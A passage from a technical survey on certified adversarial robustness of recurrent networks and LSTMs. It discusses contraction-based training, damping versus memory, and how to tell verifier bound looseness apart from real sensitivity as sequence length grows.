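The penalty is the sum of all the entries. Trained with this penalty, an LSTM that reads film reviews in both directions had between 76.8 and 84.3 per cent accuracy under three word-substitution attacks, compared with under 2 per cent after ordinary training. Each pass over the data took 25 seconds, compared with almost 5 minutes for interval training.

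The 84.3 per cent that Bouri and Saoud call "certified robust accuracy" is the accuracy under one particular attack. The matrix bounds a single step. To certify a sequence, a verifier would have to apply the matrix again at every timestep, and because all its entries are nonnegative, the bound would compound as interval radii do.

### Networks that contract by construction

A suitable formula for the weights can guarantee that a network meets the condition, whereas a penalty may leave it slightly outside. For example, one can train an unrestricted matrix $V$ and use $W_h = 0.9\,V / \|V\|_2$ in the network. The spectral norm of $W_h$ is then 0.9 whatever values $V$ takes in training.

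*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) applies this idea to a much larger family. Each network passes its state through a linear rule and a nonlinear layer whose outputs may depend on one another, so it must solve a small system of equations at each step. Every choice of the free parameters gives a contracting network, and a designer can also set a Lipschitz bound in advance. The family includes all stable linear systems, so it can represent Revol's filter, which a limit on the spectral norm would exclude. This is possible because the underlying matrix inequality, set out in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021), only requires distances to shrink in some suitable coordinate system, not necessarily the original one.

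Work on these networks continues, mainly in control engineering. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) studies how to make them smaller while keeping the guarantees. For sequence classifiers, the prescribed Lipschitz bound has the same weakness under per-frame limits as the RNN-SDP bound. Hamelbeck and Schiffer add that the prescribed bound does not cover errors in the initial state, which matter when a controller restarts its model often.

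### What damping does to memory

The main objection to this approach is that a network can't damp disturbances without also damping information. If each timestep multiplies a change in the hidden state by 0.9, the effect of changing the first of 50 frames almost disappears by the last, whether an adversary made the change or the frame really contained a different word.

A small example shows when this matters. A single unit follows $h_t = q\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ for 50 steps, and the sign of its final state is the answer. One frame is 1 or −1, and the rest are 0. An adversary may move every frame by up to $\varepsilon$. The table gives the largest radius below which the answer is safe, calculated exactly and therefore without verifier error.

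| $q$ | Total disturbance after 50 steps | Safe radius if the first frame decides | Safe radius if the last frame decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9ε | 0.0006 | 0.101 |
| 0.99 | 39.5ε | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 50ε | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1.1 | 1,164ε | 0.092 | 0.0009 |

When the output depends on the last frame, damping with $q = 0.9$ makes the network five times as robust as one with $q = 1$. When the output depends on the first frame, the same damping makes the network about 35 times less robust, because the first frame's influence shrinks while later disturbances keep arriving. A network that amplifies its state does best on that task.

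Gates allow selective memory, which a uniform limit on a plain network's recurrence does not. An LSTM can store the first frame, then hold its forget gate near 1 and its input gate near 0 so that later frames barely affect the stored value. But a verifier then has to prove that the gates stay near those values under every perturbation, so it again has to handle the products that make LSTMs hard to bound.

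The measured losses in accuracy vary widely. Thapliyal's penalty did not reduce accuracy, but a row-sum norm of 0.999 still allows a state to keep 94 per cent of its content over 64 steps, so the penalty required hardly any decay. RNN-Guard lowered the accuracy of the small LSTM by 1.3 percentage points on film reviews and 7.4 on business reviews, and that of the small plain network by 7.4 points on film reviews.

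In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, interval training reduced the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM from 89.1 to 77.6 per cent on film reviews and from 74.7 to 54.3 per cent on sorting questions by topic. A convolutional network, which has no recurrence, lost 8.0 and 9.5 points on the same tasks. One would expect the LSTM to lose more if training has to suppress error that builds up over timesteps, but the two networks differ in other ways too. Bouri and Saoud's own penalty reduced the LSTM's accuracy by only 1.7 points on topics and slightly raised it on film reviews, but it does not provide certificates.

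Isolating the effect of memory would require a task where early frames decide the answer, and none of these experiments uses one. In the tank system, water levels depend mostly on recent flows. When Hamelbeck and Schiffer searched for the most damaging pair of inputs over 100 steps, the two sequences were identical until near the end. The estimated constants had also stopped changing after about 10 steps. Older inputs had little effect on their networks, so the bound at length 100 covers little more relevant history than the bound at length 10 or 20.

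## How much of the failure is bound error and how much is real sensitivity

Certified radii usually shrink as sequences get longer, but a verifier alone can't show whether its bounds became looser or the network became more fragile. Du and colleagues found that certified radii for LSTMs get smaller with more frames, and concluded that LSTMs with fewer frames are more robust. Lin and Hong's verifier also proves less on longer sequences, but they attribute this to accumulated approximation error. A better verifier can recover certificates lost to loose bounds, but if small input changes really do change the network's answer, certifying those inputs requires a different network.

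### Trapping the true radius between two limits

For a given input, let $r^*$ be the true safe radius, the largest below which no allowed perturbation changes the class. A sound verifier certifies a radius $r_{\text{cert}}$ that is at most $r^*$. A successful attack finds a harmful perturbation of size $r_{\text{att}}$, which is at least $r^*$. The ratio of the two is a product of two factors, neither of which can be below 1:

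$$\frac{r_{\text{att}}}{r_{\text{cert}}} = \frac{r_{\text{att}}}{r^*} \times \frac{r^*}{r_{\text{cert}}} .$$

The first factor measures how far the attack falls short of the best possible attack, and the second measures how loose the bound is. If a network becomes more fragile on longer sequences and nothing else changes, both radii shrink and their ratio stays the same. If the ratio grows, either the bound has become looser or the attack has become weaker. A growing ratio is therefore evidence of accumulating bound error only if the attack is equally strong at every length.

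A simple model connects the second factor to slack. Suppose that the margin between the top two classes starts at $M$, that perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ can really reduce it by $s\varepsilon$, and that the verifier adds slack of $k\varepsilon$. Then $r^* = M/s$ and $r_{\text{cert}} = M/(s+k)$, so

$$\frac{r^*}{r_{\text{cert}}} = 1 + \frac{k}{s} .$$

A factor of 10 means that slack uses up nine times as much of the margin as the real effect of the perturbation.

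### Attacks and certificates on the same networks

Ko and colleagues made this comparison on seven plain networks and five LSTMs that classify handwritten digits. They cut each image into 4, 7 or 14 frames and allowed every frame to change. For each network they report the average radius that their verifier, POPQORN, certified, the average size of the perturbations that an attack found, and an estimate called CLEVER-RNN.

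The C&W-Ada attack searches for a perturbation that changes the predicted class, then tries to shrink it. Its score is the largest change it makes to any one frame, the same measure the certificate uses to limit changes.

CLEVER-RNN estimates the safe radius from gradients. Let $g$ be the margin between the predicted class and a rival, and let $L^t$ be the largest gradient of $g$ with respect to frame $t$ anywhere within a radius $\varepsilon_0$ of the input. (The gradient's size is measured in the norm that Hölder's inequality pairs with the perturbation's.) The score is

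$$\min\left\{ \frac{g(\bar X)}{\sum_t L^t},\ \varepsilon_0 \right\}.$$

Moving every frame by $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by at most $\varepsilon \sum_t L^t$, so CLEVER-RNN's result would be a valid certificate if the $L^t$ were exact. CLEVER-RNN only estimates them, so its result carries no guarantee. In the $\ell_1$ norm, its average is above the attack's on five of the 12 networks. For example, on the plain network with 14 frames and 32 units, the estimate averages 1.93, but the attack succeeds with an average perturbation of 1.63.

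The table gives the three radii in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The last three columns show the average attack radius divided by the average certified radius in each norm.

| Network | Frames | Units | Certified | CLEVER-RNN | Attack | Ratio, $\ell_\infty$ | Ratio, $\ell_2$ | Ratio, $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 32 | 0.0190 | 0.0831 | 0.2561 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Plain | 4 | 64 | 0.0219 | 0.1099 | 0.2957 | 13.5 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
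| Plain | 4 | 128 | 0.0243 | 0.1405 | 0.3537 | 14.6 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Plain | 7 | 32 | 0.0131 | 0.0841 | 0.2424 | 18.5 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Plain | 7 | 64 | 0.0131 | 0.1013 | 0.2660 | 20.3 | 10.3 | 7.6 |
| Plain | 14 | 32 | 0.0083 | 0.0931 | 0.2891 | 34.8 | 15.4 | 11.2 |
| Plain | 14 | 64 | 0.0087 | 0.1259 | 0.3267 | 37.6 | 17.6 | 13.4 |
| LSTM | 4 | 32 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 | 12.6 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| LSTM | 4 | 64 | 0.0218 | 0.1032 | 0.2893 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
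| LSTM | 4 | 128 | 0.0218 | 0.1227 | 0.3303 | 15.2 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| LSTM | 7 | 32 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 | 16.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| LSTM | 14 | 32 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 | 31.8 | 15.3 | 11.1 |

The ratio grows with length in every norm and at every width tested at more than one length, by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8 from 4 frames to 14. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the certified radius falls by half or more while the attack radius rises slightly, so the attack results are no evidence that the longer networks are more fragile.

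In the $\ell_2$ norm, both radii fall, but the attack's decline comes mostly from the total budget, which grows as $\sqrt{m}$ over $m$ frames. Multiplying each radius by $\sqrt{m}$ removes this effect:

| Network | Radius $\times \sqrt{m}$ | 4 frames | 7 frames | 14 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 32 units | Certified | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| | Attack | 2.75 | 2.73 | 2.84 |
| Plain, 64 units | Certified | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
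| | Attack | 3.41 | 3.03 | 3.47 |
| LSTM, 32 units | Certified | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| | Attack | 2.66 | 2.84 | 3.40 |

On the plain network with 32 units, the per-frame certified radius falls by a factor of 4.1 between 4 and 14 frames. The larger total budget accounts for a factor of 1.9, and the rest looks like bound error.

Even at 4 frames, the attack radius is 4 to 15 times the certified radius. The bounds may therefore be very loose before the sequence gets long, although some of that looseness may have built up over those 4 frames.

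Three lengths are too few to show how the ratio grows. The LSTM's $\ell_\infty$ ratio rises by about 10 per cent per frame between 7 and 14 frames. At 50 frames, it would be close to 1,000 if it kept compounding at that rate, or about 110 if it kept rising by the same amount per frame. Computing time limited how far Ko and colleagues could go with LSTMs, whose bounds took about 4 hours to compute at 4 frames and a day at 14.

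### Could the attack be getting weaker?

A weaker attack could explain the whole pattern only if its overestimate of the true radius grew by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8 between 4 and 14 frames. That is possible, because the $\ell_\infty$ attack may be far from the best attack at every length. It changes pixels by about a quarter to a third of their full range, around three times the CLEVER-RNN estimate.

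The scoring method could also cause some of the widening. A search that minimizes the total length of the change may put most of it into a few frames, which makes the largest change to a single frame bigger than necessary. In the $\ell_2$ norm, this can inflate the score by a factor of up to $\sqrt{m}$, or 2 at 4 frames and 3.7 at 14. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any pixel is the same whether measured frame by frame or over the whole image, so an attack that minimizes it can't have this problem. The ratio widens just as much in that norm.

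CLEVER-RNN provides a second check. Its $\ell_2$ estimate for the plain 32-unit network, multiplied by $\sqrt{m}$, is 1.77 at 4 frames, 1.81 at 7 and 1.90 at 14, which also suggests that the network's real robustness barely changes. But the check isn't fully independent, because both methods rely on gradients. When a tanh or a gate saturates, its gradient almost vanishes, so both methods may miss a larger change that would flip the answer. If saturation is more common in the networks with more frames, both methods would overestimate those networks' robustness.

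Together, the figures suggest that bound error is the main reason POPQORN's radii shrink as the number of frames rises from 4 to 14. They don't show how loose the bounds are, because nobody knows the true radius for any of these inputs.

### Sorting individual failures

Running a stronger verifier and an attack at the same radius can divide a weaker verifier's failures into three groups. If the stronger verifier certifies an input, the weaker one failed because its bounds were loose. If the attack succeeds, the network isn't robust on that input. The remaining inputs are undecided.

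Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on the seven-frame digit LSTM from Ryou and colleagues. At a radius of 0.01, Prover certified 63 of 100 images, GenBaB certified 84, and an attack failed on 98. Of Prover's 37 failures, at least 21 therefore come from loose bounds and at least 2 from real sensitivity. The remaining failures, at most 14, could be either. Bound error explains between 57 and 95 per cent of Prover's failures on this network.

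The same count is much less informative for the harder images. On the four-frame LSTM with 64 units, Prover certified 3 of 100 images and GenBaB certified 14, and all 100 had survived the attack. Loose bounds therefore explain at least 11 of Prover's 97 failures, but the cause of the other 86 is undetermined.

### Evidence from within one network

Ko and colleagues computed certified radii for LSTMs that read handwritten digits as sequences of pen movements, changing one movement at a time. Within the same network, later movements generally had larger certified radii than earlier ones, as in the one-frame tests by Ryou and colleagues. Accumulated approximation error could explain this, but Ko and colleagues attribute it to real sensitivity, because each movement is relative to the previous one and an early change shifts everything drawn after it.

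One of their examples is hard to explain with accumulated error alone. In a drawing of the digit 1, the starting point has a relatively large certified radius, even though a disturbance there passes through every later step. They argue that where a stroke begins has little to do with which digit it forms.

Certified radii for single words also seem to reflect real sensitivity. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question that an LSTM classified as asking about an entity, and "mountain" in one about a location. However, loose bounds can still rank words or frames sensibly, so such rankings don't show that the radii are close to their true values.

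### What else changes with length

Changing the number of frames in the digit experiments changes the network and the task as well as the number of relaxations. The input matrix $W_x$ has one column for each number in a frame, so a new frame size requires a new network. With 32 hidden units, a plain network has 6,272 input weights when it reads 4 frames of 196 pixels, but only 1,792 when it reads 14 frames of 56. The task changes because the network reads a quarter of the image at each step with 4 frames but only two rows with 14, so it has to retain more from earlier steps.

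Differences between separately trained networks can be larger than the apparent effect of length. Du and colleagues ran POPQORN on plain networks with 4 frames and found an average radius of 0.0168 with 32 units and 0.0034 with 64, a fivefold difference. On the networks from Ko and colleagues, the same change in width raised the radius from 0.0190 to 0.0219, and going from 4 frames to 14 changed it by only a factor of 2.3.

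Du and colleagues also ran a small test in which every frame could change. With 32 units, their verifier certified an average radius of 0.0126 at 2 frames and 0.0127 at 14, so it shows no decline at all. With 64 units, the radius falls from 0.0130 to 0.0074. (Some other rows in this test look misprinted. On one network, the reported radius is larger when every frame may change than when only one may, which is impossible for the true radius.)

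For the same network, with 14 frames and 32 units, the certified radius is 0.0270 when one frame may change and 0.0127 when all frames may change. The one-frame results from Cert-RNN are therefore not comparable with the multi-frame results of Zhang and colleagues.

The table lists the conditions of the main experiments that vary sequence length.

| Study | Data | Timesteps | Allowed change | Hidden units | Inputs per setting | Same network at every length |
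|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | Digit images | 4, 7, 14 | Every frame; $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ | 32–128 | 1,000 in the timing figures | No |
| Du and colleagues | Digit images | 1–14 | Mainly one frame; $\ell_\infty$ | 32–128 | 1,000 | No |
| Ryou and colleagues | Digit images | 4, 7 | Every frame; $\ell_\infty$ | 32–128 | 100 | No |
| Lin and Hong | Colour photographs | 8–32 | Every frame; $\ell_2$ | 16–128 | 50 | No |
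| Lin and Hong | Pen strokes | 30–45 | Every frame; $\ell_2$ | 16–128 | 50 | Not stated |
| Lin and Hong (LSTMs) | Digit images | 1–7 | Every frame; $\ell_2$ | 4–32 | 50 | No |
| Jacoby and colleagues | Repeated random vectors | 2–20 | Every frame; $\ell_\infty$ | 2–8 per layer | 25 | Yes |

Comparing two verifiers on the same network, inputs and radius is fair, so Lin and colleagues' direct comparison of DeepPrism and Prover is informative even though it covers only 4 and 7 frames. It is less fair to compare one verifier's results across lengths. In the photograph experiments, the same $\ell_2$ radius allows twice as large a total change at 32 frames as at 8. Lin and Hong partly avoid this by testing each input at the radius where the plain bounds first fail, but the radius then differs between lengths. They also list the randomness of training as a limitation and suggest repeating the experiments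 on several trained versions of each network.

Jacoby and colleagues kept each network fixed, but their linear template loosens over time for reasons specific to the template, and their counts need independent confirmation. Hamelbeck and Schiffer also used the same networks at every sequence length, and they searched hard for the worst perturbation. Their gap levelled off at about 30 per cent, but all of their networks contract.

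### An experiment that would separate the causes

A cleaner test would use one network that gives an answer after every frame, so that the same weights can process the first 5, 10, 20 or 50 frames of a sequence. The experimenter would keep only inputs that the network classifies correctly at all these lengths and record the original margin at each length. Otherwise, a longer prefix might look more robust because it contains more evidence for the right answer.

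The total size of the perturbation should also stay fixed. With a separate $\ell_2$ limit on each frame, back-substitution ends with the following perturbation term, where $a_t$ is the coefficient row on frame $t$:

$$\varepsilon \sum_t \|a_t\|_2 .$$

With a limit of $R$ on the length of the whole change, this becomes

$$R\,\Big( \sum_t \|a_t\|_2^2 \Big)^{1/2} .$$

The verifier would have to use the second formula for the intermediate intervals as well as the final scores. This fixes the limit on the adversary's total perturbation, but a longer sequence still gives the adversary more frames to distribute it over. A stricter version would let the adversary change only the first five frames, then run the network on known frames. The adversary would then have the same choices at every length, while the chain of relaxations would still grow with the sequence.

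Exact answers on small networks would show how far to trust the attack. For a ReLU network with a few hidden units, exact star sets can often decide robustness over 20 steps, and a binary search over the radius would give the true robust radius, $r^*$. The ratio $r_{\text{att}}/r^*$ would then measure the attack's weakness, and $r^*/r_{\text{cert}}$ would measure the bound's looseness. If the attack stayed within 10 per cent of $r^*$ at 5, 10 and 20 steps, its results at 50 steps would be more credible, though still not proof.

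Plain networks are the practical place to start, since Ko and colleagues completed all their experiments except the LSTM bounds in about 10 hours on one graphics processor. Full back-substitution over 50 steps needs about 12 times as many substitutions as over 14, which is manageable for a modest number of inputs. Training several copies of each network, some with a contraction limit and some without, would show how much the results vary between training runs and whether the limit helps.

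The decline in $r_{\text{cert}}$ would come from bound error if $r^*$ stayed level. If both fell by the same factor, the decline would come from real sensitivity, which tighter bounds could not reverse. Plotting the logarithm of $r^*/r_{\text{cert}}$ against sequence length would also show how the looseness grows. A straight rising line would mean it multiplies by a constant factor at each step, and a curve that levels off would mean the network damps old error as fast as the verifier adds new error.
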